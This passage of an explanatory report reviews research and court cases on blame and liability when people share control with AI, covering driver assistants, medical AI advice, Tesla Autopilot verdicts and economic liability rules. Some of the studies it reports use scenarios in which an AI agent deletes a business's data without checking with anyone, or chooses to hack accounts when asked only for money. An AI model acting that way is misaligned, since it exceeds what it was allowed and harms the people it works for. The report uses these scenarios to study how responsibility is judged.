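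Lima and colleagues asked participants only about the adviser, and in their stories the judge always followed the advice. Their first experiment therefore can't show how people would divide the blame between an AI adviser and a judge who was free to ignore it. In the swapped hacking story, Brown received 30 points more blame for following the AI's instruction than the AI did for giving it. That gives some indication, although an instruction to commit a crime is an extreme form of advice.

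Other comparisons of AI and human advisers have had similar results. *Exploring Responsibility Attribution in Realistic Scenarios Involving Intelligent Agents* reports no significant difference between an AI and a human whose wrong medical advice had cost a patient money. In *Cause and Blame Attribution to AI and Human Agents*, Qiao, Belkin and Lagnado asked 298 people about AI and human therapists. Carro and Lagnado describe the judgments as relatively similar. However, *The AI Double Standard* (2024) describes a study in which 513 people read about a decision that put others at risk. When the decision led to harm, they blamed an AI less than they blamed a human or a corporation.

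*Intelligence brings responsibility* by Longin, Bahrami and Deroy (2023) provides the best evidence on how people judge the person who receives the advice. Its 746 participants rated responsibility from −100 to 100 in stories where a human drives and an AI assistant only gives warnings, by voice or by vibrating the steering wheel. When the car crashed, they rated the driver 28 points lower if the assistant was active than if it was inactive, and the assistant 47 points higher. The driver's rating was still 68 points above the assistant's. It made no difference whether the assistant spoke or vibrated the wheel.

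Longin and colleagues then gave 194 people the same crash stories without mentioning AI. Participants no longer held the warning system more responsible when it was active. The driver's average responsibility rating was still 17 points lower when the system was active, but the difference was not statistically significant in the main analysis. With so few participants, the study could easily have missed a modest effect, so ordinary warning systems may also lead people to hold the driver less responsible.

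MIT IDE's *The Algorithm Let Them Do It; The Algorithm Helped Them Do It?* (2022) similarly reports that input from an AI makes its users seem less responsible for racial bias. Nyilasy and colleagues found that working with an AI made the human seem more responsible, but they compared an AI partner with a human one, while Longin and colleagues compared a driver who had an AI's help with one who did not. Both findings could be correct if an AI relieves a person of some responsibility, but of less than a human colleague would.

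### What people mean when they blame a machine

Someone who blames an AI may be blaming the company behind it. In *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim?*, Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026) tested this with 199 people acting as jurors. Each participant read two of four stories about harm involving generative AI, such as an agent that deletes a business's data. For each story, participants divided the fault among the victim, the user, the company that deployed the AI and the AI itself. Among those who passed an attention check in both stories, 36% assigned some fault to the AI at least once.

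The researchers then explained that an AI cannot legally be at fault and asked participants to divide the blame again without it. In 71 of the 97 judgments that had blamed the AI, participants now gave a larger share to the victim, the user or both. If they had meant the company when they blamed the AI, they should have moved the AI's share to the company. Often they scaled up the remaining shares in proportion, as one might if the AI had been a separate party. But in 26 judgments, the victim or the user received more than proportional scaling would explain.

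Three participants divided the blame for a leaked manuscript identically, giving 10% to the victim, 40% to the company, 35% to the user and 15% to the AI. When they could no longer blame the AI, they each divided the blame differently. One moved the AI's whole 15% to the company. Another raised the other three shares proportionally. The third raised the victim's share to 25% and the user's to 45%, and reduced the company's to 30%.

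Participants' comments varied in the same way. One assigned 65% of the fault to the agent that deleted the data because it had acted "without checking with anyone first", and nothing to the company. Another gave the agent 35% but noted that it could delete files only if the company's settings allowed this. The hacking studies also suggest that people do not blame the AI merely as a stand-in for its developer, since participants who could blame the developer directly still blamed the AI almost as much.

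People may instead mean that the machine malfunctioned. In a thought experiment by the philosophers Christopher Hitchcock and Joshua Knobe, a machine short-circuits when two wires touch a battery at once, though only one of them is supposed to touch it. People say that the misplaced wire caused the short circuit, even though both wires had to touch the battery. Sytsma ran six studies of this case with 1,492 participants and found that participants also called the faulty part "responsible" and "to blame". He argues that they used these words to mean that something had violated a norm, without making a specifically moral judgment.

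This explanation fits an agent that deletes the wrong files better than it fits the assistant in Longin and colleagues' study. Participants held that assistant more responsible for a crash when it was active than when it was not. They strongly agreed that it was a tool, but still held it partly responsible. In PsyPost's *Held responsible yet mere tools*, Longin speculates that the assistant got more credit than blame because people relax their standards when nobody gets hurt.

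Some people seem to blame the machine itself. According to Scimex, participants in Joo's experiments blamed an AI considerably more for offences such as racist photo labels when they thought it had a more human-like mind. In some versions, Joo encouraged this belief by giving the AI a name, an age, a height and a hobby. Nguyen and colleagues found at most a weak link between the fault people assigned to an AI and the mental abilities they attributed to AI systems. But they had asked about the systems participants used every day, not the one in the story.

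A blame rating alone doesn't show which of these meanings people had in mind, so it would be a mistake to treat the sum of the AI's and the company's ratings as the share of damages that people want the company to pay.

### What makes the difference

Researchers most often propose perceived autonomy as the explanation, and Nyilasy and colleagues measured it directly. Participants thought the employee had more freedom to decide when the partner was an AI. In one study, this difference statistically accounted for about 5 of the 12 points of extra responsibility. The researchers did not vary autonomy independently, so it may not have caused even those 5 points. They found no evidence that beliefs about the AI's mind or a threat to the employee's self-worth explained the effect.

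More autonomy does not always bring more blame. In the hacking studies, the AI's blame ratings rose when it chose the method itself, but did not rise further when it also chose the goal. Perhaps people care mainly about who chose the harmful act, so it matters little to them whether the AI also chose the goal of getting money.

Intention and breaking a norm are harder to separate from autonomy. When Brown asked only for money, the AI acted freely, broke the law and intended to take the money, so its high ratings could reflect any of these. In Study 1, 26% of participants' explanations referred to intention or foreseeability, 20% to autonomy and 18% to breaking a norm. Breaking a norm can't be the whole explanation, because the AI also broke the law when Brown ordered the hacking, but was blamed much less.

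People seem to weigh closeness to the harm mostly when comparing parties of the same kind. Carro and Lagnado cite earlier research in which people considered a human who carried out a harmful act more of a cause than the human who ordered it. In Study 5, when Brown had asked only for money, participants likewise rated the tool that broke into the accounts as more of a cause (78 points) than the language model that directed it (69 points). But when Brown himself ordered the hacking, participants rated him as more of a cause than either component, even though he was furthest from the act.

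The findings also differ on whom people hold responsible when they know little. Stojilović and colleagues' participants blamed a self-driving taxi slightly more than a human taxi driver after a vaguely described crash, whereas Nyilasy and colleagues' participants shifted responsibility towards the human. This may be because the self-driving taxi had no human partner whom people could suspect instead. An experiment could test this by varying both the presence of a partner and the amount of information.

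## Do juries decide as the blame experiments predict?

Real juries have decided too few cases of shared control to show whether the experiments predict verdicts. Mock jurors, who make legal judgments about invented cases, do judge similarly to participants in blame experiments when a human wrongly overrides a machine. The prediction that juries will be lenient toward manufacturers is less certain. In Benavides, the jury put two-thirds of the fault on the driver, which is consistent with that prediction, but it also ordered Tesla to pay $200 million in punitive damages.

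### Where lay judgment departs from the law

The blame experiments are a better guide to verdicts on points where people's ordinary views already match the law.

| Point | Courts | Participants in experiments | Do they agree? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Party that acts last | Rarely excuse the earlier party for that reason | Blame the later driver about as much as the earlier one | Yes |
| Overseer's ability to react | Require only what a reasonable person could have done | Blame an overseer who had formal control, often regardless of the chance to react | Partly |
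| Foreseeable inattention | May count it against the developer | Seldom shift responsibility to the car or its maker | Mostly not |
| Machine as a party | Cannot assign it fault | Often assign it some | No |
| Shares that total 100% | Require them when dividing compensatory damages | Give ratings that add up to more, unless researchers ask for shares | Depends on the question |

Courts and experiment participants disagree less than they seem to about the ability to react, since a court, like most participants, would blame a driver who chose to read the news. Their difference over foreseeable inattention matters more to developers, because a court can hold the same lapse in attention against both the driver and the company.

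Making shares total 100% also means that each party's share depends on how much the juror blames the other. Suppose a juror would rate the driver's blame at 90 and the company's at 45. Converted to shares, that is 67% and 33%. If the driver had behaved better and the juror had rated both at 45, the company's share would rise to 50%, although its conduct was the same. A low percentage for the company may therefore mean only that the driver behaved very badly.

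### Doctors who accept or reject AI advice

Tobia, Nielsen and Stremitzer (2021), in *When Does Physician Use of AI Increase Liability?*, asked a representative sample of about 2,000 American adults for a legal judgment. Participants read about a doctor treating a woman with ovarian cancer. An AI system recommends either the standard dose of chemotherapy or one five times as large, and the doctor accepts or rejects the advice. The treatment harms the patient in every version. Each participant read one version and rated, from 1 to 7, whether a reasonable physician could have made the same decision. A higher rating implies a lower risk of liability. The researchers analysed 1,356 responses after excluding people who had failed comprehension checks or had other problems.

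The ratings did not support many legal scholars' expectation that malpractice law, which favours standard care, would discourage doctors from following unusual AI advice. Participants thought it most reasonable to accept advice to give the standard dose and least reasonable to reject it. When the AI recommended the unusual dose, they rated a doctor who gave the standard dose as slightly less reasonable than one who followed the AI.

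Tacconelli, Merane and colleagues (2026), in *How Following Medical Artificial Intelligence Advice Can Mitigate Malpractice Liability*, repeated the experiment in 2023 and 2024. They analysed responses from 1,202 American adults, 1,358 German adults and 248 German doctors. The lay participants imagined being jurors and the doctors imagined being medical experts in the case, because German courts rely heavily on experts whom they appoint themselves. The average ratings in the two studies were:

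| AI's advice | Doctor's decision | US adults, 2020 | US adults, 2023 | German adults | German doctors |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard dose | Accepts | 5.77 | 5.45 | 5.24 | 6.03 |
| Standard dose | Rejects | 3.87 | 4.74 | 4.73 | 5.31 |
| Unusual dose | Accepts | 5.09 | 5.16 | 4.80 | 6.07 |
| Unusual dose | Rejects | 4.55 | 5.03 | 4.94 | 5.79 |

All four groups thought it more reasonable to accept standard advice than to reject it. But among Americans the difference fell from 1.90 points to 0.71, and the studies do not show why. In the later study, it made no significant difference whether the doctor accepted or rejected the unusual dose.

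Like the participants in the driving experiments, these mock jurors were harsh on a human who wrongly overrode the machine. But they were fairly lenient towards a doctor who failed to correct its error. People are less lenient towards supervising drivers who do the same, perhaps because a driver who ignores the road is visibly neglecting a duty, while following an approved medical tool looks like ordinary care.

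Neither study involved a claim against the AI's developer, so the two studies can't show how a jury would divide fault between the developer and the doctor. The participants also heard no expert witnesses, who would normally tell a jury what competent doctors do.

### Radiologists who miss what the software found

A doctor's liability may depend heavily on whether the software got the answer right. Brown University's *Use of AI complicates legal liabilities for radiologists, study finds* (2025) describes a randomised experiment by Michael Bernstein and colleagues, in which more than 1,300 people judged two malpractice claims. In one, a radiologist had missed bleeding in a patient's brain. In the other, a radiologist had missed an abnormality in a patient's chest, and the patient died after the delay in treatment. Participants read one of five versions, which differed in what they said about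 AI. In the brain case, the share who sided with the patient was:

- 56% when the story did not mention AI
- 50% when the AI had also missed the bleed
- about a third when the AI had missed it and participants learned how often its "normal" results were wrong
- nearly three-quarters when the AI had found it

The radiologist made the same mistake each time. Bernstein calls the increase when the AI was right an "AI penalty" and suggests people think of AI as "magic". He says information about error rates made participants more sympathetic to radiologists who contradicted the AI.

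A correct alert gives a radiologist a reason to look again, so some penalty for ignoring it is fair. How large a penalty is fair depends on how often the software raises false alarms. Suppose, with invented figures, that 10 of 1,000 scans show a bleed. The software flags 9 of them, but also 99 of the 990 scans without one. Only 9 of its 108 alerts are correct, and a radiologist who dismissed every alert would be right eleven times out of twelve. A jury sees only a case where the alert was correct and, without the error rates, may think ignoring it was obviously foolish.

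The radiologist's procedure also matters, because jurors can take it as evidence of care even when it doesn't help the patient. Penn State's *How AI is integrated into clinical workflow lowers medical liability perception* describes a follow-up with 282 mock jurors. In both versions, the AI flagged a brain scan and the radiologist wrongly concluded that there was no bleed. When the radiologist had read the scan only once, with the AI's result already available, nearly 75% of participants thought the radiologist had breached the duty of care. That fell to 53% when the radiologist had read the scan both before and after seeing the AI's result.

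Fear of this penalty could also make doctors worse at correcting AI's mistakes. Grayson Baird, who worked on both studies, says that radiologists have an incentive not to disagree with AI, because a patient's lawyer can use the disagreement against them. Patients may then undergo unnecessary tests, and doctors may defer to the AI when they have good reason not to.

### Will juries go easy on manufacturers?

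Awad and Levine expected juries to be biased towards absolving the manufacturer when both the driver and the car had erred. They thought courts would then put too little pressure on companies to improve their designs, and suggested federal safety rules instead. Marchant (2020) predicted nearly the opposite for autonomous vehicles. He expected jurors to be particularly harsh on exotic AI and to award larger and more frequent punitive damages. He also thought lawyers could argue after almost any crash that the car should have avoided it.

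The two forecasts could both be right, since Awad and Levine's forecast is about cars that a human supervises. An experiment with judges supports Marchant's forecast for cars that drive alone. Rachlinski and Wistrich (2022), in *Judging Autonomous Vehicles*, surveyed 967 trial judges, mostly American. In one scenario, glare from a mirrored building caused a taxi to hit a pedestrian who was jaywalking and had glanced at her phone. Half of the judges read that a human was driving, and the other half read that the taxi drove itself. The judges also learned that both kinds of car had similar accident rates.

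On average, judges assigned 52% of the fault to the self-driving taxi and 43% to the human-driven one. The pedestrian could recover damages only if the taxi's share was at least half, so her claim would have succeeded with 67% of judges against the self-driving taxi and 51% against the human driver. In a second scenario, other judges awarded an average of $330,000 for pain and suffering against the self-driving taxi and $256,000 against the human-driven one, although the median was $100,000 for both. Legal training evidently did not remove the bias. But no human shared control of the self-driving taxi, so the experiment does not test Awad and Levine's forecast.

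The jury in Benavides blamed the driver more than Tesla, which fits the blame experiments' forecast. This is weak support, because the driver, George McGee, was speeding, had reached for his phone and had admitted fault. An unbiased jury might also have given him 67% of the fault. The jury also did not clear Tesla, which it found a third responsible. To measure bias, researchers would have to give mock jurors the same crash with a human in Autopilot's place and compare the shares of fault.

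The punitive award fits Marchant's forecast better. Awad and Levine's participants knew almost nothing about the manufacturer's conduct, so they had little reason to be angry with the company. The Benavides jury heard evidence about Tesla's marketing, its warnings and its decision to let Autopilot run on unsuitable roads. An experiment that measures blame for a car's error can't predict how jurors will punish a company for years of business decisions.

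### Two earlier wins for Tesla

Tesla won both of the earlier trials that news reports and law firms usually compare with Benavides. Clyde & Co's *Latest Verdict Against Autonomous Vehicle Manufacturer Will Embolden Plaintiffs with Similar Claims* (2025) summarises them. In 2023, a jury awarded nothing to Justine Hsu, a California driver who sued after her Model S swerved into the central barrier on Autopilot and injured her. According to CarExpert's *California jury finds against plaintiff in Tesla Autopilot case*, jurors told Reuters that driver distraction was to blame and that Tesla had clearly warned the car could not drive itself. Participants in the blame experiments reasoned similarly, often saying that the driver had agreed to supervise.

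The second case concerned Micah Lee, whose Model 3 left the road in 2019, hit a palm tree and caught fire. Lee died, and his two passengers, one of them an eight-year-old boy, were badly hurt. The plaintiffs asked for $400 million plus punitive damages. Carrier Management (2023) reports that the jury voted 9–3 for Tesla on the fourth day of deliberations, finding no manufacturing defect. Tesla had argued that Lee had been drinking and that Autopilot may not have been on. If Autopilot was off, Lee was not sharing control with it, so the verdict is weak evidence for or against Awad and Levine's forecast.

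According to Axios' *Tesla Autopilot verdict sends a chill across the industry* (2025), the Benavides verdict two years later was the first in which a jury found that such a fatal crash was not only the driver's fault.

### Why one verdict settles little

The Benavides jury had far more information than participants in blame experiments get. Insurance Journal reports that over three weeks it heard from Tesla engineers, outside experts, the dead woman's family and McGee. McGee testified that he knew he was completely responsible for operating the car but had expected Autopilot to help if he made a mistake. "I do feel like it failed me," he said. Such testimony may have helped jurors see his inattention as partly caused by Tesla, a view that participants in experiments rarely take.

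The victims were also bystanders. Hsu sued over a crash that jurors thought she had caused, but nobody could say that about a couple standing beside a parked car. Nguyen and colleagues cite research by Valerie Hans, who found that jurors held companies to a higher standard than individuals but were also suspicious of injured people who sued. Jurors have less reason to be suspicious of a bystander. Innocent victims can still lose, though, as Lee's passengers did.

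The case was also unusual because the victims had already settled with McGee. Carrier Management (2025) reports that jurors knew this but set compensatory damages at $129 million.

The biggest problem is that most strong cases never reach a jury. Suppose a claim is worth $40 million if it succeeds, and a trial would cost each side $2 million. If both sides think the plaintiff has an 80% chance of winning, the plaintiff expects to gain $30 million from a trial and the company expects to lose $34 million. Any settlement between those figures is better for both. If the company thinks the plaintiff's chance is only 30%, it expects to lose $14 million and will not offer the $30 million the plaintiff expects from a trial. The cases that go to trial are therefore mostly ones where the sides disagree about the likely result.

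Tesla's refusal of a $60 million settlement in Benavides fits this pattern, as the company probably expected to win or to pay much less. A similar case, brought against Tesla and the driver by Johna Story's daughter, settled in 2026 on undisclosed terms. In 2023, a Tesla on Full Self-Driving killed Story, 71, on an Arizona highway after she left her car to help direct traffic around an earlier crash in blinding sun glare. Claims Journal's *Tesla Settles Lawsuit Over Deadly Crash Involving Full Self-Driving* (2026) calls Story's death the first known pedestrian death linked to Tesla's automation.

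This claim looked strong. Story was a bystander, and her death had prompted federal regulators to investigate whether the software could cope with poor visibility. The regulators had found other crashes in which the system failed to detect that glare or dust was impairing the cameras, or warned the driver too late. A jury might have blamed Tesla more than the Benavides jury did, but the case settled, so there is no percentage to compare. The settlement also doesn't prove that the claim would have succeeded, because Tesla may have wanted to avoid publicity or another unpredictable trial.

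Plaintiffs also drop weak claims or settle them for small sums before trial. Tesla's two wins and one partial loss therefore can't be used to estimate how often juries would side with a manufacturer. The Benavides verdict may have changed which cases settle, by making both sides expect larger awards.

### What instructions, experts and verdict forms could correct

Judges can correct some misunderstandings, but simply stating the law may create new ones. After Nguyen and colleagues told mock jurors that an AI could not be at fault, many moved its share of the blame to the victim or the user. A better instruction would explain that fault in the machine's design belongs to whoever designed it. A verdict form could also let jurors assign the machine a percentage of the fault, which the court would add to the company's.

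Courts already combine an employee's share of fault with the employer's. In Spencer v. Johnson, a Pennsylvania case cited by Nguyen and colleagues, the jury gave an employee 19% of the fault and the employer 45%. The court added the two shares, and the total of 64% put the employer over the state's 60% threshold for joint liability. An AI system is not an employee, so a court would need a legal basis for treating it the same way. Automatically adding the AI's share to the company's would also be unfair if jurors had blamed the AI for something the company could not reasonably have prevented.

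Expert evidence has the best experimental support, because of the effect of error rates in the radiology study. The equivalent for driving would be evidence about how slowly people notice a failure and take over, which might persuade jurors to judge a supervising driver by what people can actually do. But when Zhai, Gao and colleagues varied whether a test driver could have stayed alert, participants' judgments hardly changed. Experts may have to explain the evidence in detail before it makes a difference.

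A special verdict form makes jurors answer separate questions before they assign percentages of fault. In a case of shared control, the form could ask whether an attentive driver would have had time to react, and whether the developer should have expected inattention. In an experiment by Nguyen and colleagues, participants answered yes-or-no questions about whether each party had caused the harm, had a duty to prevent it and was able to prevent it. When these answers implied that one party was more at fault than another, participants gave that party at least as large a share as the other in 84% of comparisons. But when the answers for two parties were identical, their shares were within 10 points of each other only 37% of the time. Separate questions might therefore help a jury decide who was more at fault, but they probably wouldn't help it decide whether the developer's share should be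 33% or 45%.

Judges must also decide whether to tell jurors what their percentages will cost each party. In the last part of the experiment, a calculator showed participants what each party would have to pay. Some participants also learned of a rule with a threshold, such as one that gives victims nothing if they are 50% at fault. These participants changed their percentages enough to cross the threshold in 10 of 258 judgments, usually in the victim's favour. One lowered the victim's share of the fault from 50% to 49% but gave the same reasons as before. Overall, learning of such a rule raised the proportion of outcomes on the victim's side of the threshold by about 4 percentage points.

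Real juries may respond more strongly than experiment participants to the legal effect of their decisions. Nguyen and colleagues cite a study by Best and Donohue, which found that juries were less likely to put a victim's share of fault above 50% in states where this would end the claim. That study compared states, so other differences between them could explain the result.

Legal language may change how people assign fault. Cho and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Understanding Attitudes toward Autonomous Vehicle in Tort Liability*, a registered experiment with 6,200 participants in South Korea. Of these, 4,200 judged accidents in legal terms such as "comparative negligence", and the other 2,000 judged the same accidents in everyday words. Comparing the two groups should help show how far ordinary blame ratings can stand in for legal judgments, at least for fully autonomous cars. The comparison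 does not isolate the effect of wording, because the researchers added the second group later and did not show it the videos about the law that the first group watched.

Instructions on punitive damages can be too loose to restrain a jury. According to Hanson Bridgett (2025), a law firm, the instructions in Benavides barred the jury from awarding a sum that would financially destroy Tesla. The company was then worth about $1 trillion, so the $200 million award was roughly 0.02% of its value. For a company of that size, the practical limits on punitive damages come from statutory caps and from judges who review the award.

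## Which liability rule gives both developer and overseer a reason to take care?

Under simple assumptions, the developer and the overseer both have a reason to take care if the developer pays for every accident except those in which the overseer was negligent. For this rule to work, courts must be able to tell whether the overseer was paying attention. Making the overseer pay can work equally well, but only if buyers can judge how safe a machine is and can afford the damages.

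Economists judge liability rules mainly by their effect on behaviour before an accident. The usual aim is to minimise the cost of care plus the expected harm, which is the probability of an accident multiplied by the loss. This differs from minimising accidents, because some precautions cost more than the harm they prevent. It also leaves out fairness, so who pays matters only if that changes what people do.

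### A worked example

In this invented example, a machine errs in 10% of uses, and each uncaught error does 100 units of harm to a bystander. The developer can lower the error rate to 4% by spending 2 units per use on better design. An attentive overseer catches 60% of the errors, but staying attentive takes effort equivalent to 1 unit per use.

| Who takes care | Cost of care | Uncaught errors | Expected harm | Total cost |
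|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 0 | 10% | 10 | 10 |
| Developer only | 2 | 4% | 4 | 6 |
| Overseer only | 1 | 4% | 4 | 5 |
| Both | 3 | 1.6% | 1.6 | 4.6 |

It is best if both take care, but the second precaution adds much less than the first. Careful design reduces harm by 6 if nobody is watching the machine but by only 2.4 if somebody is, because an attentive overseer would catch most of the errors anyway. Attention likewise reduces harm by 6 with the careless design and by 2.4 with the careful one. Each party therefore has some reason to rely on the other to take care.

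The developer also decides first. Shavell (1982), in *Torts in Which Victim and Injurer Act Sequentially*, modelled accidents in which one party acts, anticipating how a second will respond. He showed that liability rules lead both parties to behave well if they lead the second to act optimally when, and only when, the first has done so. This result may fail in an extension of the model. In the example above, the overseer should watch regardless of what the developer has done, so the developer's reason to be careful must come from what it will pay.

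### Four rules compared

Assume for now that buyers can't tell how much the developer has spent on safety, so a safer machine does not sell for more. The table shows each party's best choice under each of four rules, given the other party's choice.

| Who pays for the harm | Developer's choice | Overseer's choice | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overseer | Doesn't spend, because 2 would save it nothing | Watches, because 1 saves 6 | 5 |
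| Developer | Spends, because 2 saves 6 | Doesn't watch, because 1 would save nothing | 6 |
| Each pays half | Doesn't spend, because 2 would save 1.2 | Watches, because 1 saves 3 | 5 |
| Developer, unless the overseer was negligent | Spends, because 2 saves 2.4 | Watches, because 1 saves 4 | 4.6 |

Overseer liability has the same effect as the old doctrine of last clear chance, which put the loss on whoever had the last opportunity to prevent it. The overseer is careful, but the developer has no reason to be. Developer liability reverses this, leaving the overseer with no legal reason to take care. That would matter less in a car than the table suggests, because drivers who may die in a crash have a reason to watch the road even if they will never pay damages.

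The last rule works because each party bears the whole cost of its own carelessness. An inattentive overseer expects to pay 4, which is more than attention costs. If courts charged that overseer only for errors that attention would have caught, the expected payment would be 2.4, still more than attention costs. The developer then knows it will pay for any errors an attentive overseer misses. Its expected cost per use is 4 with the careless design and 3.6 with the careful one, including the 2 it spends on the careful design.

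The improvement over overseer liability is only 0.4 per use, or 8%. With other figures, it could be much larger or disappear. For example, if the better design cost 3 instead of 2, it would not be worth adding when the overseer is attentive, and the total cost would be 5 under both rules.

### Why splitting the loss fails

If liability is split equally, each party pays for its precautions in full but gets only half the benefit. *Moral Hazard in Teams* (Holmstrom, 1982) analyses the same problem in firms, where people who share the proceeds of joint work are tempted to free-ride. *Automatorts* (Talley, 2019) applies the idea to road accidents, where the risk depends on several people's precautions.

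No other split of the loss solves the problem. If the overseer is watching, better design costs 2 and prevents 2.4 of harm, so the developer will pay for it only if it bears at least 83% of the loss. If the developer has been careful, the overseer's attention costs 1 and also prevents 2.4 of harm, so the overseer will watch only if it bears at least 42%. These shares add up to 125%.

Some splits would even leave a careful developer worse off. Suppose the developer bears 60% of the loss and the overseer 40%, and that overseers learn from experience how often their machine errs. They watch the careless machine, because attention saves them 2.4, but not the careful one, because it would save them only 0.96. The expected harm is 4 in both cases, so a developer that spent 2 on safety would not reduce its expected liability.

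Under comparative fault, juries set the percentages after hearing what each party did, rather than applying a fixed split. If a court could assess the developer's care as accurately as the overseer's, a careful party would pay nothing and both would have reason to be careful. In a preliminary analysis, Talley finds that negligence rules and strict liability with a negligence defence can both work this way when people and automated cars share the road. But under a negligence rule, the injured bystander bears the loss if everyone was careful. The court must also decide how much the developer should have spent. Talley thinks it makes little sense to ask whether software took due care at the moment of the crash, so courts would have to examine how the company designed and built it.

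The team problem arises only if two parties can prevent the same accident. Langlais and Li (2024), in *Which Liability Laws for Artificial Intelligence?*, model a robot that works by itself in some conditions and under human control in others, and assume that a court can verify which conditions applied. Only the manufacturer can reduce the danger when the robot works by itself, and only the user can when it is under human control. Any combination of strict liability and negligence then leads both to take the right amount of care. The manufacturer may still spend too much or too little on research, because in this model it is a monopolist.

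The choice of liability rule therefore matters more for a level 2 car, where the software and the driver are supposed to prevent the same collisions, than for a car that clearly hands over control.

### When buyers can judge safety

Now suppose the buyer is also the overseer, must pay for any harm, and can see how safe each machine is. The careless machine costs the buyer 5 per use on top of the basic price, made up of 1 in attention and 4 in expected damages. The careful machine costs 4.6, with 2 in a higher price, 1 in attention and 1.6 in expected damages. Buyers choose the careful machine, so the developer has a reason to make it despite never paying damages.

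Hay and Spier (2005) proved in *Manufacturer Liability for Harms Caused by Consumers to Others* that consumer liability alone can lead to the right product design, care in use and number of sales. The result holds in competitive markets for products such as lawnmowers, cars and guns, if consumers can observe how safe the product is and can pay for all the harm they do.

Making the overseer liable stops working when the overseer can't pay. Suppose the overseer in the example can pay at most 50 of the 100 in damages. The careless machine now costs the overseer 3 (1 in attention and 2 in expected damages) and the careful one costs 3.8, so the overseer buys the careless one. The total cost goes back to 5, and victims bear 2 of it. Hay and Spier propose that the developer pay whatever the overseer cannot. The developer then adds its expected payments to the price, so the overseer again compares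 5 with 4.6 and buys the careful machine. But this does not fully restore the overseer's incentive to pay attention. An overseer with only 20 to lose would save 0.48 in expected damages by watching the careful machine, which is less than the 1 that attention costs, and so would not watch it.

Hay and Spier also found that their solution can fail badly if consumers differ. In their example, a product costs $10 to make. Harmless users are 99% of the population and value it at $12.99. The other 1% each do $300 of harm and value it at $310.01. If the manufacturer has to pay for the harm and can't tell the two groups apart, it must charge at least $13, which the harmless users won't pay. Once they leave, the price rises to $310 and only the harmful users still buy.

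Careful users are less likely to subsidise careless ones when a car or an AI agent sends usage data to its developer. Hay and Spier assumed that manufacturers usually cannot control how people use a product after the sale. But Tesla had a record of the Key Largo driver's repeated lockouts from Autopilot. It could have charged him more or restricted his use, so careful drivers would not have had to subsidise him.

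Buyers' ability to judge safety is more doubtful. Few motorists could have known how easily a glance reset Ford's distraction timer, let alone what a better timer was worth. Insurers might judge safety for them and charge less for safer models, if they have enough claims data. A hospital can test diagnostic software on its own scans before buying it, so the argument for relying on the buyer is stronger for hospitals.

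Moving liability from one party to another may achieve little when prices can adjust to offset the change. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (2026) models an AI provider whose customers build their own products on its system. Making the provider liable directly increases investment in safety but indirectly reduces it. In one case, the provider recovers the cost of liability through higher fees, and neither investment nor anyone's profits change.

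### When courts cannot verify attention

The negligence defence works only if a court can find out whether the overseer was watching. Courts that always gave overseers the benefit of the doubt would in effect impose developer liability, with a total cost of 6 in the example. If they instead inferred inattention from the accident itself, they would impose overseer liability, with a total cost of 5.

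Real courts would get some cases right. Suppose the developer has been careful, and that courts detect an inattentive overseer with probability d and never blame an attentive one. An inattentive overseer then expects to pay 4d. Attention costs 1, so the overseer will watch only if d is above 25%.

Wrongly blaming attentive overseers weakens the developer's incentive to take care. If courts blame an attentive overseer with probability f, the developer pays for only a fraction 1 − f of the accidents that happen despite attention. Better design then saves the developer 2.4 × (1 − f), which is less than its cost of 2 when f exceeds one-sixth. If jurors judged attentive drivers as harshly as Beckers and colleagues' participants judged distracted ones, and blamed more than one in six attentive drivers, the developer in this example would stop paying for better design.

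The evidence of attention varies by task. Cameras and phone records can show what a driver was looking at, though not whether their mind was wandering. A database's search history can show whether a lawyer looked up a citation. A record of how long a radiologist had a scan open proves very little, because reading time is not a reliable measure of care.

### Manufacturer residual liability

Guerra, Parisi and Pi (2021), in *Liability for robots II*, give the fullest analysis of the rule with the negligence defence. They call the rule manufacturer residual liability. Hay and Spier use a similar name for a different rule, under which the manufacturer pays because the consumer has run out of money.

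In their model, negligent operators (the overseers) and negligent victims bear the accidents they cause, and the manufacturer pays if both were careful. The total cost of accidents and care is

(wz / r) × p(x, y) × L + wx + zy + r

where x is the operator's care and w is how much they use the robot. The letters y and z stand for the victim's care and activity, such as how carefully and how far a pedestrian walks. The probability of an accident depends on both parties' care through p(x, y), and L is the loss. The manufacturer's spending on research is r. Doubling it halves the expected harm. Operators have to take care every time they use the robot, so their care is multiplied by use. Research is not, because an improved algorithm stays improved.

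If everyone else's behaviour is fixed and w × z × p × L is 10,000, research plus expected harm totals r + 10,000/r. This total is 250 if r is 50, 200 if r is 100, and 250 if r is 200. The best amount of research is 100, where the last dollar spent prevents one dollar of harm. A manufacturer that pays for the harm bears the same total, so it also chooses 100.

Guerra and colleagues would hold the manufacturer liable when nobody was negligent, because negligence law can enforce only precautions that a court can check. A court can often tell whether an operator ignored a warning light, but not whether a company should have spent another year on research. This liability gives the manufacturer a reason to take the precautions that courts can't assess. For the same reason, the victim doesn't have to prove that the robot was defective. The rule covers accidents in which the robot met a situation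 its designers had not foreseen.

Under this arrangement, however, careful operators pay nothing for accidents, so they use the robot too much. Guerra and colleagues suggest that the manufacturer charge them the expected liability for each mile or operation. Cars already record their mileage, so this would be fairly easy. If operators bore the remaining liability instead, they would need to give the manufacturer a reason to take care by paying more for safer robots, which is difficult when they cannot tell how safe a robot is.

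The manufacturer would also have a reason to install recorders and decision logs, because proof of the operator's negligence would save it from paying. It can usually collect this evidence more easily than the victim can. But it has little reason to share evidence that hurts its own case, as the dispute over crash data in Benavides showed. Courts using this rule would probably have to require manufacturers to keep complete logs and share them with both sides.

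Guerra and colleagues found no place where the rule is in force. They leave for later research how it would work if operators dislike risk, markets are not competitive, or courts and parties know too little about each other's care. Talley argues that strict liability would discourage people from adopting automated cars. It makes someone pay for every accident an automated car causes, even if the victim's own carelessness is a defence, whereas careful human drivers pay nothing under a negligence rule.

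The biggest problem with applying manufacturer residual liability to shared control is that the manufacturer owes no compensation when the overseer has been careless. George McGee admitted he was at fault in Key Largo, so Tesla would have owed no compensation under this rule, instead of a third of it. Ford would probably owe nothing for San Antonio. The rule is stricter on manufacturers than present law when the overseer was careful, but more lenient in the typical case, where the overseer carelessly failed to intervene.

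In the model this hardly matters, because the threat of liability makes every operator careful. The model includes research that makes the operator's care less necessary, but not design features that prompt the operator to take more care, such as a driver-monitoring camera. With these features, the rule may give the developer the wrong incentive. A camera that records a driver's inattention protects the developer from liability, while one that makes the driver look up may not save it any money. Courts could correct this by refusing the defence to a developer that failed to take reasonable steps to keep the overseer attentive, but they would then have to judge part of the design, which the rule was meant to avoid.

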